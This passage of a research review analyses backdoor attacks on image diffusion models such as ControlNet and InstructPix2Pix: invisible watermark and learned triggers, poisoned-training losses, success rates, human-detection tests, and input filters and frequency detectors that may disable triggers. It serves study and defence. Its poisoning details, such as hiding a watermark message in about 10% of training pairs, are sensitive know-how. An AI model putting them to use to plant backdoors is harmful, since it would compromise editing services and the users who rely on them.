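On a black-and-white edge map, PSNR depends only on how many pixels change, because every change is the full 255 levels. If a logo's outline adds 1,500 white pixels to a 512 by 512 map, it changes 0.57% of the pixels, and the PSNR is about 22.4 decibels. If the original lines cover 5% of the map, shifting the whole drawing diagonally by one pixel changes up to 10% of the pixels, and the PSNR can fall to about 10 decibels. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, but its PSNR is far worse than the logo's.

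LPIPS works better for small shifts in photographs, but its weights come from people's judgements of photographic images with effects such as blur and noise. Those people did not judge whether a stray outline belongs in an edge map or whether a skeleton has an extra arm. A blurred line in a pose map is harmless, while a single extra dot may look like an extra joint. LPIPS could therefore overstate the visibility of one trigger and understate that of another.

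Pan and colleagues' LPIPS values for their marked maps are hard to interpret because nobody appears to have established the value at which people start to notice a mark on a control map. To find out, researchers would have to show people a set of altered maps, ask whether they notice a mark, and compare their answers with the LPIPS scores.

### No human test of control maps

Neither ControlNet study lists a test with human viewers among its measurements, and there appears to be no published test of whether people notice triggers in control maps. The claims that people would miss these triggers are based on distance scores and the researchers' own judgement.

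Lapid and Dubin write in their abstract that the attack remains "imperceptible in raw inputs". Their only evidence is their example photographs, because their similarity scores measure the generated pictures, not the logo. The claim also can't apply to the edge maps, where they say the logo's outline stays clear, so an operator who looks at the map could see the logo even if it is faint in the photograph.

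Pan and colleagues measure their triggers, but they call the mark on the input image a "visible trigger" when describing their method, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of superior stealth. They also count a small rise in FID as stealth, but a model with an obvious trigger, such as a bright red square, can still produce excellent pictures from clean maps.

The same gap exists elsewhere in research on diffusion models. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues add a faint, noise-like trigger to the random noise from which generation starts, and describe it as "plausible to human perception". They support this by measuring the distance between clean and triggered images in two ways. On portraits 256 pixels wide, the largest change to any pixel value is 0.05, compared with 0.80 for earlier triggers, and the overall (Euclidean) distance is 12.74, down from 19.84.

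The new trigger is 16 times fainter when measured by its largest change, but only 36% closer to the original when measured by overall distance. This is probably because it changes much of the image slightly, while an older trigger, such as a pair of glasses, changes a small area a lot. The new trigger may well be harder to see, but confirming that would require a test with viewers. People also have no reason to look at the starting noise, so this result would be weak evidence about whether an operator would notice a trigger in a map on their screen.

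### Trained viewers and traffic signs

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) describes a backdoor in image classifiers whose trigger is a slight, smooth warp of the image. To test whether people would notice the warp, Nguyen and Tran chose 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and asked 40 people which of the 50 images were genuine. They repeated the test with four older kinds of trigger and collected 2,000 answers for each of the five kinds. The viewers learned beforehand how the attacks worked, so the test measured whether informed reviewers could spot the triggers.

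| Trigger | Triggered images judged clean | Clean images judged triggered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The viewers could often recognize the warp. They classified 72% of the images correctly, mistaking 38.6% of the triggered images for clean and 17.4% of the clean images for triggered. Nguyen and Tran write that 38.6% is not far from the 50% expected of random selection, but random selection would also have mislabeled half of the clean images.

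A standard way to separate eyesight from suspicion is the sensitivity index from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of triggered images that viewers catch and $F$ is the share of clean images that they wrongly call triggered, the index is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A viewer who calls everything triggered gains nothing, because $F$ rises along with $H$. For the warp, $H$ is 61.4% and $F$ is 17.4%, so $d'$ is about $0.29+0.94=1.23$. Zero would mean that viewers could not distinguish the images at all. Under the usual assumptions, 1.23 means that viewers who saw one clean and one triggered image would pick the right one about 81% of the time.

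The blended picture is the closest of the five to a faint logo, and trained viewers caught it 98.6% of the time, so a transparent overlay isn't necessarily invisible. This result doesn't show whether people would notice Lapid and Dubin's logo at a strength of 0.3, because Nguyen and Tran don't give the opacity of their blended picture.

The test was also easier than real inspection in one respect, because each set of 50 contained both versions of every sign and viewers could compare them from memory. An operator who receives a single map can't do that. Nguyen and Tran also don't report how long viewers looked, and a person who studies a small picture for a minute may find a warp that they would miss in two seconds.

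### One altered picture among five

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people tried to find the one poisoned image in a group of five, after being briefed on what backdoor triggers typically look like. The test used 200 groups of images for each of three datasets. On all three, the viewers chose the wrong image nearly 80% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

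The newer test gives stronger evidence of invisibility than WaNet's, even for an informed reviewer. Its fooling rate of 80% can't be compared directly with WaNet's 38.6%, because a guesser would be wrong 80% of the time in the newer test and 50% in WaNet's. With WaNet's $d'$ of 1.23, viewers would find a warped image among five about 57% of the time, so WaNet's fooling rate in the newer test would be roughly 43%, far below 80%.

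The average detection rate can be close to chance even when one viewer does better than chance. If 19 viewers found 20% of the poisoned images and one found 30%, the average would be 20.5%. That viewer would have found 60 images in 200 groups, compared with about 40 expected from guessing, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The individual result would matter more than the average to a company that could hire such a person.

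Viewers can also score at chance because they weren't trying. The published table covers only the new attack, with no easier trigger to check for this. Nguyen and Tran's results include such a check, because the same procedure gave detection rates above 90% for all four older triggers.

### From photographs to maps

Neither human test used control maps, and most marks are easier to see on a plain background. *A Set of Generalized Components* shows a Hello Kitty picture blended into photographs. The picture was easy to find on an all-white area and much harder to see against a complex background, although this is the paper's own visual judgement. An edge map of a leafy garden might hide a few extra lines, but a pose map is mostly empty black. If trained viewers find a blended trigger in nearly every photograph, they would presumably find it at least as easily in a pose map at the same opacity.

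People might also notice a warp. The two warped traffic signs that Nguyen and Tran's viewers detected most often were a circle that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Edge maps of buildings are full of straight lines, and the program that draws a pose map normally makes every limb straight. A warp that bent those lines or limbs would look wrong to someone who knew the format, but the same warp would probably go unnoticed in an edge map of a tree.

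Untrained users may overlook a mark on a depth map that they would question in a photograph, because few people know what a normal depth map looks like. The software that extracts these maps also makes mistakes, so a user who sees a stray shape may assume it is one of them.

The five-picture result is the hardest to apply to maps. Edge detection usually removes very faint patterns from a photograph, so a trigger that no viewer notices may never reach ControlNet. An attacker who marks the map directly avoids this problem but has to hide the pattern in the map, which is probably easiest in a depth map.

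### A sound test for maps

The simplest reliable test is a forced choice, in which a viewer sees two control maps, one clean and one with the trigger, and has to say which was altered. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The maps should come from different scenes, or viewers could find the trigger just by comparing two versions of the same scene.

With 400 independent choices and a result near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points in each direction. Choices by the same person are not independent, because some people have better eyesight or more experience. Ten choices each from 40 viewers are therefore better than 200 each from two. The viewers should include people who work with ControlNet regularly. Researchers should publish each viewer's score and include some obvious triggers to check that viewers are paying attention.

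Viewing time should match the situation being simulated. Two seconds per map might represent an operator clicking through previews, while unlimited time would suit a reviewer investigating a complaint. Whether viewers can zoom in or raise the brightness also matters, because a silhouette that is invisible on a dim laptop may stand out on a brighter screen.

The instructions to viewers depend on which meaning of "imperceptible" the researchers want to test. To test side-by-side similarity, they can show a clean map as a reference and ask which of two other maps is identical to it. To test informed reviewers, they should show examples of the trigger before the forced choice starts. Viewers standing in for ordinary users shouldn't be told about triggers. Researchers could ask them to reject any map that looks faulty, then compare the rejection rates for clean and triggered maps.

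A study of whether people notice a logo like Lapid and Dubin's should test the photographs and the edge maps separately at each trigger strength, and measure the attack success rate on the same images. At a strength of 0.2, viewers might do no better than chance at spotting the logo in the photographs but still find it in almost every edge map.

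## Invisible triggers in photographs given to image-editing models

Editing models such as InstructPix2Pix take the photograph directly rather than through an extractor, so faint patterns that an edge detector would discard can serve as triggers. Chen and colleagues made such triggers with digital watermarking programs.

### A watermark as the trigger

An invisible watermark is a message hidden in the pixels of an image, usually to prove who owns it. Chen and colleagues chose watermarking programs that use two neural networks. The backdoor needs only the encoder, which takes a photograph and a message and produces a copy of the photograph with slightly different pixels. The other network, a decoder, recovers the message from the copy.

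Chen and colleagues start with 10,000 examples from the InstructPix2Pix training data, each with a photograph, an instruction and the correctly edited picture. At a poison rate of 10%, they poison about 1,000 of them. In each one, the encoder hides the same 100-bit message in the photograph, and the same target picture replaces the correct edit, but the instruction is unchanged. They then continue training the released InstructPix2Pix on the mix of clean and poisoned examples.

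The editing model only has to learn to output the target whenever a photograph has the watermark, whatever the instruction asks for, so it doesn't need to decode the message. To use the backdoor, an attacker embeds the same message in a new photograph with the same encoder and submits the watermarked copy.

Chen and colleagues also present the method as protection for photographers. An owner could watermark a photograph so that anyone who tries to edit it gets the target picture instead. This would work only with editing models that contain the backdoor.

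### The two-part loss

The training loss has two parts, each applied to both the poisoned and the clean examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}^{\text{backdoor}}_{\text{noise}}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{backdoor}}_{\text{pixel}}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{clean}}_{\text{noise}}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{clean}}_{\text{pixel}}$$

The noise loss is the ordinary squared error of the predicted noise. For the pixel loss, the training program uses the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate the finished picture in compressed form:

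$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

It then decodes this estimate into pixels and computes the mean squared error against the correct picture, which is the target for a watermarked photograph and the proper edit for a clean one.

Chen and colleagues say that the noise loss alone is not enough, but they don't explain why. The mixing formula suggests a reason. Substituting it for $z_t$ gives

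$$\lVert\hat z_0-z_0\rVert^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

Estimating the picture from the predicted noise multiplies the squared error in that noise by about 0.01 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.99 and the picture is almost clean, and by 99 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01. The pixel loss therefore puts most of its weight on very noisy pictures, where the conditioning image matters most. The decoder complicates the exact relation, but the weighting should still favour those pictures.

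Chen and colleagues trained models with each part of the loss alone and with both together. The last column shows how well an edit matches the requested change, as measured by CLIP. The original model scores 0.207.

| Watermark | Loss | ASR | EAR | Match with the requested change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | Noise only | 62.4% | 11.2% | 0.194 |
| StegaStamp | Pixel only | 95.8% | 0.8% | 0.154 |
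| StegaStamp | Both | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.208 |
| RoSteALS | Noise only | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.164 |
| RoSteALS | Pixel only | 95.2% | 2.4% | 0.161 |
| RoSteALS | Both | 89.4% | 0.3% | 0.211 |

The pixel loss makes the backdoor reliable, and the noise loss preserves ordinary editing. With RoSteALS, using both losses lowers the attack success rate by about 6 percentage points.

A data poisoner can't choose the victim's loss, so the noise-only rows better represent that threat, and the backdoor in them is poor. At an error attack rate of 11.2%, a user who made ten ordinary edits would have about a 70% chance of seeing the target at least once. The success rates of 89% and above apply to an attacker who trains the model and distributes it.

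### Three watermarks compared

With both parts of the loss and a poison rate of 10%, Chen and colleagues tested three watermarks on 1,000 photographs:

| Watermark | ASR | EAR | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 95.6% | 0.0% | 31.9 dB | 0.055 |
| RoSteALS | 89.4% | 0.3% | 28.4 dB | 0.031 |
| VINE | 55.2% | 11.4% | 37.9 dB | 0.003 |

These rates use the MSE rule with a threshold of 0.1 and apply to unaltered files. JPEG compression, blurring or cropping can lower them.

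VINE changes the photograph least by both measures, but it made the worst trigger. The model trained with it failed to produce the target for nearly half of the watermarked photographs and produced it for one clean photograph in nine. The sensitivity index used for human viewers, when applied to the models, is about 1.3 for VINE and 4.0 for RoSteALS, so the VINE model could distinguish marked photographs from clean ones only to a limited extent.

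As the poison rate increased, RoSteALS approached StegaStamp's ASR, but its EAR also rose noticeably. StegaStamp had a high ASR at every poison rate tested, with a lower and steadier EAR.

Chen and colleagues describe the StegaStamp and RoSteALS models as comparable to the original at ordinary editing, and their edits do match the requested change about as well. But all three backdoored models seem to preserve less of the photograph. The CLIP similarity between a clean photograph and its edited version fell from 0.822 with the original model to 0.759 with StegaStamp, 0.745 with RoSteALS and 0.685 with VINE. The StegaStamp model never produced the backdoor's target from a clean photograph, so accidental triggering can't explain its drop. The additional training could have lowered the similarity even without poisoned data.

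The evidence that people would miss these watermarks is the similarity scores and some example pictures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for StegaStamp and RoSteALS are relatively low, but write that the marked photographs still look similar to the originals. They did not test this with viewers.

### Distance in latent space

InstructPix2Pix never sees the photograph's pixels directly, only the latent that the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ produces from them. A watermark that barely changes the latent gives the network little to detect, even if it changes many pixels. Chen and colleagues measure the change as the distance between the latents of the original photograph $x_i$ and the watermarked copy $x_{w,i}$:

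$$r_i=\lVert\mathcal{E}(x_{w,i})-\mathcal{E}(x_i)\rVert_2$$

StegaStamp produced the largest distances and the most successful backdoor. Chen and colleagues assume that a larger distance makes a better trigger. They later conclude that large distances are "key to the attack's success", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

VINE's developers designed it to survive editing, so its poor result is surprising at first. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, added ring-shaped patterns to 1,000 photographs at low, middle and high spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes across a picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. Editing models, including InstructPix2Pix, mostly removed the middle- and high-frequency patterns but left the low-frequency ones largely intact. Blurring had a similar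 effect, so the team trained VINE on blurred pictures, which favoured storing its message in the low frequencies.

A watermark that survives editing may still be a poor trigger. VINE's decoder was trained to detect its particular pattern. The backdoored editing model has to learn to detect the same pattern from only about 1,000 marked examples, using latents from an encoder built for ordinary pictures. The mark may be faint in those latents even if VINE's own decoder can detect it clearly.

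Three watermarks are too few to establish that latent distance determines success, because two unrelated rankings of three items would match perfectly one time in six. Whether the more successful triggers also change the photograph more depends on the measure. They do by LPIPS, but by PSNR, RoSteALS changes the photograph more than StegaStamp even though it works less often.

Chen and colleagues trained StegaStamp themselves but downloaded pretrained versions of the other two watermarks. They also trained the VINE editing model with smaller batches because graphics memory was limited. Either difference could have affected the results.

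The distance also ignores whether the watermark moves every latent in the same direction. A large change in a different direction for each photograph could be harder to learn than a small, consistent one. For a direction $w$ in latent space, a simple measure of how well the two groups separate is

$$\frac{\lvert w^\top(\mu_{\text{marked}}-\mu_{\text{clean}})\rvert}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average latent in each group and $\Sigma$ describes how much ordinary photographs vary. A faint watermark could score well on this measure if it pushed all latents in a direction in which photographs rarely differ.

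A better experiment would use one watermark at several strengths. Researchers could multiply the pattern that the encoder adds, $x_w-x$, by 0.5, 1 and 2, train several models at each strength, and compare the ASR with the latent distance. This would keep the message, the encoder and the type of pattern the same.

### Triggers learned for each photograph

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) trained a small network to generate triggers tailored to the model under attack, whereas a watermarking program creates its pattern without using any information about the editing model. They worked with inpainting, in which the user erases part of a photograph and the model fills the gap according to a prompt. The trigger has to stay outside the gap because the erased pixels should all be zero, and any other value would reveal it.

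The training alternates between two tasks. In one, the editing model $\theta$ stays fixed while the trigger network $g$ learns to add a pattern that makes the model produce the target $y$. In the other, the trigger network stays fixed while the editing model learns to produce the target from marked photographs and ordinary results from clean ones. If $S_\theta(x)$ is the picture that the model generates from the erased photograph $x$, the trigger network solves

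$$g^*=\arg\min_g\;\lVert S_\theta(x+g(x))-y\rVert^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lvert g(x)\rvert\le C\ \text{at every pixel}$$

The limit $C$ keeps the pattern faint, and each poisoned photograph gets its own pattern. The attacker controls the training throughout, so this is a poisoned-model attack.

Li and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, with $C=0.04$ and a picture of a hat as the target. They generated about 40,000 pictures:

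| Model | FID, clean inputs | LPIPS, clean inputs | MSE from the target, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.064 | not reported |
| Backdoored, one target | 1.01 | 0.064 | 0.00685 |
| Backdoored, two targets | 1.02 | 0.063 | 0.00144 and 0.00207 |

They report no ASR, but the average error sets a lower limit on it. If the average MSE is $m$, the share of outputs with an MSE of at least $\phi$ can't exceed $m/\phi$. With $m=0.00685$ and Chen and colleagues' threshold of $\phi=0.1$, at least 93% of the outputs would count as successful attacks, assuming both studies use the same pixel scale. For the two-target model, the lower limit is about 98% for each target.

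Li and colleagues also gave triggered photographs to a model without the backdoor, a comparison that many studies of diffusion backdoors lack. They wanted to show that a model's owner could use the trigger to recognize stolen copies. The clean model's outputs had an average MSE of about 0.45 from the hat, compared with 0.026 for the backdoored model, so the trigger doesn't produce the hat by itself. However, 0.026 is nearly four times the error in their main experiment with the same target, and they don't explain the difference. An average of 0.026 guarantees only that the pass rate is at least 74%.

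Chen and colleagues object that Li and colleagues' triggers "remain perceptible to human observers", but they give no measurement. The pattern's limit of 0.04 per pixel allows a rough check. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel can change by about 10 grey levels, and the PSNR is at least 28.0 decibels. If they run from −1 to 1, it can change by about 5 levels, and the PSNR is at least 34.0 decibels. RoSteALS and StegaStamp, the two watermarks that worked well, average 28.4 and 31.9 decibels, so by PSNR the learned triggers may be closer to the original photographs than both.

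The objection could still be right, because a pattern that changes sharply from one pixel to the next may look grainy even when its PSNR is good, and enlarging a 64-pixel picture makes the grain coarser. But Li and colleagues also call their triggers invisible based on example pictures, so neither side has tested whether people can see them.

### Photograph triggers against text triggers

An editing model also reads an instruction, and an attacker can put the trigger there instead. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanEdit*, compared five ways of marking the photograph, four ways of marking the text, and their own combination of a white patch in the photograph with an exclamation mark in the instruction. The poison rate was 4%. These are the results for InstructPix2Pix when the target was a fixed picture:

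| Attack | Trigger in | ASR | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Photograph | 75% | 2.5% |
| TrojDiff | Photograph | 72% | 15% |
| WaNet | Photograph | 67% | 2.5% |
| Refool | Photograph | 60% | 17.5% |
| Color | Photograph | 52% | 30% |
| BAGM | Text | 94% | 13% |
| PSF | Text | 92% | 21% |
| VillanDiffusion | Text | 90% | 5% |
| BadT2I | Text | 30% | 30% |
| TrojanEdit | Both | 98% | 0% |

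Triggers in the photograph worked 52–75% of the time, and three of the four text triggers worked 90–94% of the time. With the fourth, BadT2I, the target appeared equally often with and without the trigger. Guo and colleagues classified the outputs with an image-recognition network that was just over 90% accurate on the targets, so differences of a few points mean little.

Text triggers harmed ordinary editing more than photograph triggers did. On clean inputs, the similarity between the photograph and its edited version was 70–77% for models with text triggers, 80–84% for models with photograph triggers, and 84% for the combined attack.

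WaNet's warp is the best evidence in this comparison about faint triggers, since trained viewers found it much harder to spot than patches or reflections. Its success rate was 8 points lower than that of BadDiffusion's trigger but 7 points higher than that of Refool's fake reflection, so subtlety doesn't seem to have determined how well a trigger worked. The comparison can't show whether photograph triggers are limited to about 75% success, because StegaStamp reached 95.6% on the same editing model with a different loss and more poisoned data.

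Guo and colleagues contradict themselves about which trigger dominates when a model learns both together. Their abstract says the model relies mainly on the stronger one, "often the visual modality", while their introduction says this is typically the text. Their results support the introduction. After ordinary training on examples that contained both triggers, the text trigger, an exclamation mark, worked 96.45% of the time on its own, while the visual trigger, a patch, never did. The network apparently learned the easier signal, and training didn't require it to learn the other.

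They also try to prove that text must dominate, but they assume that the text trigger influences training more from the start. They then show only that the photograph's share of the learning stays below a fixed fraction of the text's, and wrongly conclude that it shrinks to zero.

Their remedy rescales the gradients, which are the adjustments that training makes to the network for each trigger. If $G_t$ and $G_v$ are the gradients for the text and visual triggers, the method divides $G_t$ by $\rho=\lVert G_t\rVert/\lVert G_v\rVert$ and multiplies $G_v$ by it. The new sizes are

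$$\lVert G_t/\rho\rVert=\lVert G_v\rVert,\qquad \lVert \rho\,G_v\rVert=\lVert G_t\rVert$$

The two sizes therefore swap places instead of becoming equal, so the weaker trigger has the stronger influence. With this method, the two triggers together worked 98.83% of the time, and neither worked alone. That result is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which trains the model to produce the target from each trigger separately. The code may include a step that the paper omits, such as training the model to ignore single triggers.

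The combined attack does not work for someone who can alter only the photograph, because the patch alone has no effect. The patch is also plainly visible.

### A hidden drawing that reappears

Older editing software often uses a simpler method called image-to-image generation. The program adds noise to the photograph and then removes it while following a prompt. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much noise it adds, and therefore how much the result can differ from the photograph.

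*Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hides triggers in photographs given to image-editing models. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, and alters some of the waves to conceal a second picture. When the backdoor works, the model outputs the hidden picture, so an attacker can choose a new target after training by hiding a different one.

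The ASR with a fixed picture of a hat was 99.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.4% on Realistic Vision 4.0, a related model. The rates with Chinese characters that the model had not seen in training were 97.6% and 98.1%. Chen, Pan and colleagues give no rule for when an output counts as the target, so these figures can't be compared with the MSE-based ones for InstructPix2Pix.

The trigger works less well at higher noise settings. At 0.2, the target was clear. At 0.4 and 0.6, it began to blend with the background, and above 0.8 the output looked like an ordinary picture. This is probably because the noise covers the trigger along with the photograph. The mixing formula multiplies both by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so a faint pattern soon becomes much weaker than the noise. InstructPix2Pix avoids this problem because it receives a noise-free copy of the photograph at every step.

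An image editor can turn a faint shape hidden in a photograph into visible content without any poisoned training. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, hid logos in pictures and gave them to two unmodified commercial editors. A logo differed from its surroundings by only 2 of 255 colour levels. When the instruction asked for a related object, such as a car for a Mercedes-Benz logo, Gemini drew the logo on it in 52.3% of cases and GPT in 36.5%. Without the hidden logo, the average was 2.7%. The Parasite experiments, which also hid the target in the photograph, should have included an unpoisoned model to show how much of their success came from the backdoor.

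### Fainter triggers and lower success

Within a single method, a stronger trigger usually works better. Chen, Pan and colleagues varied a coefficient that sets the strength of the hidden second picture. They judged by eye that the trigger was easy to notice at 0.25 and nearly impossible to see below 0.1. Attack success and the quality of ordinary outputs declined somewhat at low values, and at 0.01 the quality collapsed, probably because the network could no longer detect the trigger. They recommend 0.05, but admit that some triggers are still detectable.

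Sun and colleagues found a similar trend with logos. For nearly every logo, the attack succeeded more often as the colour difference increased from 1 to 2, 5 and 10 levels. They estimated visibility with a formula for the smallest change an average observer would notice. By this estimate, all the logos were invisible at 1 and 2 levels, some were visible at 3, and all were visible at 4 and above.

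The trend doesn't hold across methods. Changing every pixel by 2 levels gives a PSNR of 42.1 decibels, and a logo that covers only part of the picture gives a higher one. By PSNR, these logos are fainter than VINE's watermark, yet Gemini responded to them about as often as the VINE model responded to its trigger, without any training on them. Conditions were favourable because the pictures had plain backgrounds and the instructions asked for related objects. When the instruction asked for a bag instead of a car, the Mercedes-Benz logo appeared only 4% of the time. Still, a faint pattern with a familiar shape may be easier for a network to use than a stronger one that looks like noise.

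A trigger can also be fully visible and still arouse no suspicion. In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the trigger for image-to-image generation. The style covers the whole picture, so there is no added mark to find. The attack success rate (ASR) was 61.5%, compared with 90–99.5% for three earlier attacks in their table. They call this slightly lower, accept it as a tradeoff for stealth, and suggest that the model sometimes fails to recognize the style.

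Zhang, Pan and colleagues found that with the style trigger, the backdoor also activates when an ordinary user asks the model for a picture in the style of Van Gogh. They present this as an advantage for the attacker, but it makes accidental discovery more likely.

### Watermarks and control maps

None of these studies tested whether an invisible trigger in a photograph still works after an extractor has turned the photograph into a control map. What follows is therefore inferred from how the watermarks and extractors behave.

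The PSNR values correspond to typical pixel changes of about 3 levels for VINE, 6 or 7 for StegaStamp and 10 for RoSteALS. A straight edge in the earlier Canny example needed a step of more than 50 levels, so an edge detector would probably remove most of each watermark. The 95.6% for StegaStamp is therefore not a good estimate for ControlNet.

If the attacker marks the control map directly, a depth map is the most likely place for a faint watermark. ControlNet might even learn the watermark more easily than InstructPix2Pix, because the small network that encodes the control map is trained together with ControlNet and can adapt to the trigger. But watermarking programs learn to hide patterns in the texture of photographs, and a smooth depth map has little texture.

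A Canny edge map can hold almost no faint changes, because its pixels are only black or white. An attacker could still scatter a few altered pixels among existing lines or shift a line slightly, and people might overlook this in a crowded drawing. Such a trigger would go unnoticed because of its position and size, whereas the watermarks in photographs rely on low contrast.

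## Input filters, data checks and retraining

An operator can disable a trigger without finding it. Blurring or cropping every uploaded photograph also alters any trigger hidden in it, so the backdoor may no longer activate. Chen and colleagues tested how well two of their watermark triggers still work after eight such changes. No comparable test appears to exist for control maps.

### Altering every photograph

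The changes and their strengths come from *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for watermark robustness. Chen and colleagues left out VINE because its backdoor worked poorly even on unaltered photographs.

| Change to the photograph | StegaStamp ASR | StegaStamp EAR | RoSteALS ASR | RoSteALS EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 0.3% |
| Random erasing | 92.6% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 1.5% |
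| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 8.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 61.8% | 0.3% |
| Brightness | 77.7% | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.4% |
| Contrast | 68.1% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 0.2% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 0.0% | 18.6% | 0.2% |
| Crop, then enlarge | 19.7% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

JPEG compression, which many websites apply anyway, offers almost no protection, but rotating the input photograph nearly eliminates the attack. With RoSteALS, the target appeared about as rarely for rotated photographs with the watermark as for those without it.

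Compression also raised the StegaStamp model's EAR from zero to 8.3%. At that rate, someone who edited ten compressed photographs would have about a 58% chance of seeing the target at least once, so the backdoor is easier to discover by accident than the original EAR suggests.

The figures for blur and cropping may hide large differences between mild and strong changes. *WAVES* uses five evenly spaced strengths for each change, and Chen and colleagues report one ASR for each change without saying whether it is an average. If the StegaStamp trigger kept its usual ASR of 95.6% at the mildest strength and fell to 0% at the other four, the average would be $95.6/5=19.1\%$, close to the 20.1% for blur and the 19.7% for cropping, so a light blur might not affect the trigger.

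The strength also determines how much a legitimate user's picture is degraded. The *WAVES* blur covers 4 to 20 pixels, and Chen and colleagues' photographs are only 256 pixels wide, so the strongest blur would wipe out most facial detail. An editing model keeps close to the photograph it receives, so the edited picture would presumably be blurred too. Cropping away 10% of the area removes about 5% of the width and height, which many people would accept, but cropping away half removes 29% of each. An operator could rotate a photograph, edit it and rotate the result back, but this would damage the corners. A rotation of one or two degrees would do very little damage, but with only one figure for rotation, it is unclear whether so small an angle is enough.

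A low ASR also doesn't guarantee a good edit. Under the MSE rule, a half-formed target counts as a failed attack even though it ruins the user's picture. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the quality of ordinary edits after each change.

In these tests, the attacker didn't prepare for the filter. Someone who distributes a poisoned model could add rotated, cropped and blurred copies of the watermarked photographs to the training data, and the backdoor might then survive all three changes. Unfortunately, the blur test didn't include VINE, whose developers trained the watermark on blurred pictures for a similar reason.

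Research on watermark removal suggests other filters. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of invisible watermarks, reports that shifting an image by several pixels or regenerating it with a diffusion model can remove some of them. A small shift would barely inconvenience the user. But the backdoored model doesn't use the watermark's original decoder, so a change that stops the decoder from detecting the watermark may not stop it from triggering the backdoor. Nobody appears to have tried either filter on watermark triggers.

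### Filters for control maps

The filters in this part are all untested ideas.

For edge maps, an operator can blur the photograph before edge detection or raise the detector's thresholds. Both remove faint outlines, whether they belong to a logo or to anything else with the same contrast, so a threshold high enough to remove the logo would also remove many folds in clothing and soft shadows. An attacker could respond by increasing the logo's contrast. If customers submit finished edge maps, the operator cannot use either method.

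Blur is more promising for depth maps, because they are mostly smooth. It would weaken a faint, fine-grained pattern but not a broad, gradual one, and it would make the edges of objects somewhat less sharp.

An operator could read the joints from a submitted pose map and redraw the skeleton with standard software. This would remove a silhouette like the one in Lapid and Dubin's pose experiment, however faint or bold it was. A simpler program could count the joints and reject any figure with more than the usual 18. Neither method would stop a trigger made of a complete extra skeleton. The operator could compare the number of skeletons with the number of people in the prompt, but many prompts don't specify a number.

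Mirroring may be the easiest filter to apply to any kind of map. The operator flips the map from left to right, generates the picture and flips the result back. Lapid and Dubin always put their logo in the lower right corner, so a flipped map would have a reversed logo in the lower left. Their ControlNets were never trained on a logo there. Lettering would come out reversed, and prompts that mention left or right would need adjusting. An attacker who expected this could train on both versions.

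### A detector based on image frequencies

A detector tries to recognize triggered inputs instead of altering all of them. Zeng, Park and colleagues built one for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021). It uses the discrete cosine transform to measure how strong each frequency is in an image. Sharp edges produce strong high frequencies, but in ordinary photographs strength falls steeply as frequency rises, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

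Triggers disturb this pattern. A pasted block has a sharp border, and a faint blend of two unrelated photographs makes neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. To avoid relying on known triggers, Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on clean photographs and on copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blended pictures. It detected 98.5% of triggered images on average when tested on triggers it hadn't seen.

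The detection rate leaves out the false alarms. Half of each test set was clean, so they follow from the published accuracy:

$$\text{false alarm rate}=1+\text{detection rate}-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

This gives about 1.4% for celebrity faces, 2.3% for small pictures of objects and 12% for German traffic signs. When Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on the small pictures and tested it on the traffic signs, it still caught at least 96% of each trigger type but also rejected about 63% of the clean signs. Retraining it with 100 clean signs cut the false alarms to about 17%, but it then caught only 46% of the blended triggers.

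Edge maps are a much bigger change than a new set of photographs. Take a single row of $N$ black pixels with one white pixel at position $m$, where a thin line crosses it. Apart from a scaling factor, the wave with frequency $k$ has the strength

$$D_k = 255\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(m+\tfrac12\right)k\right]$$

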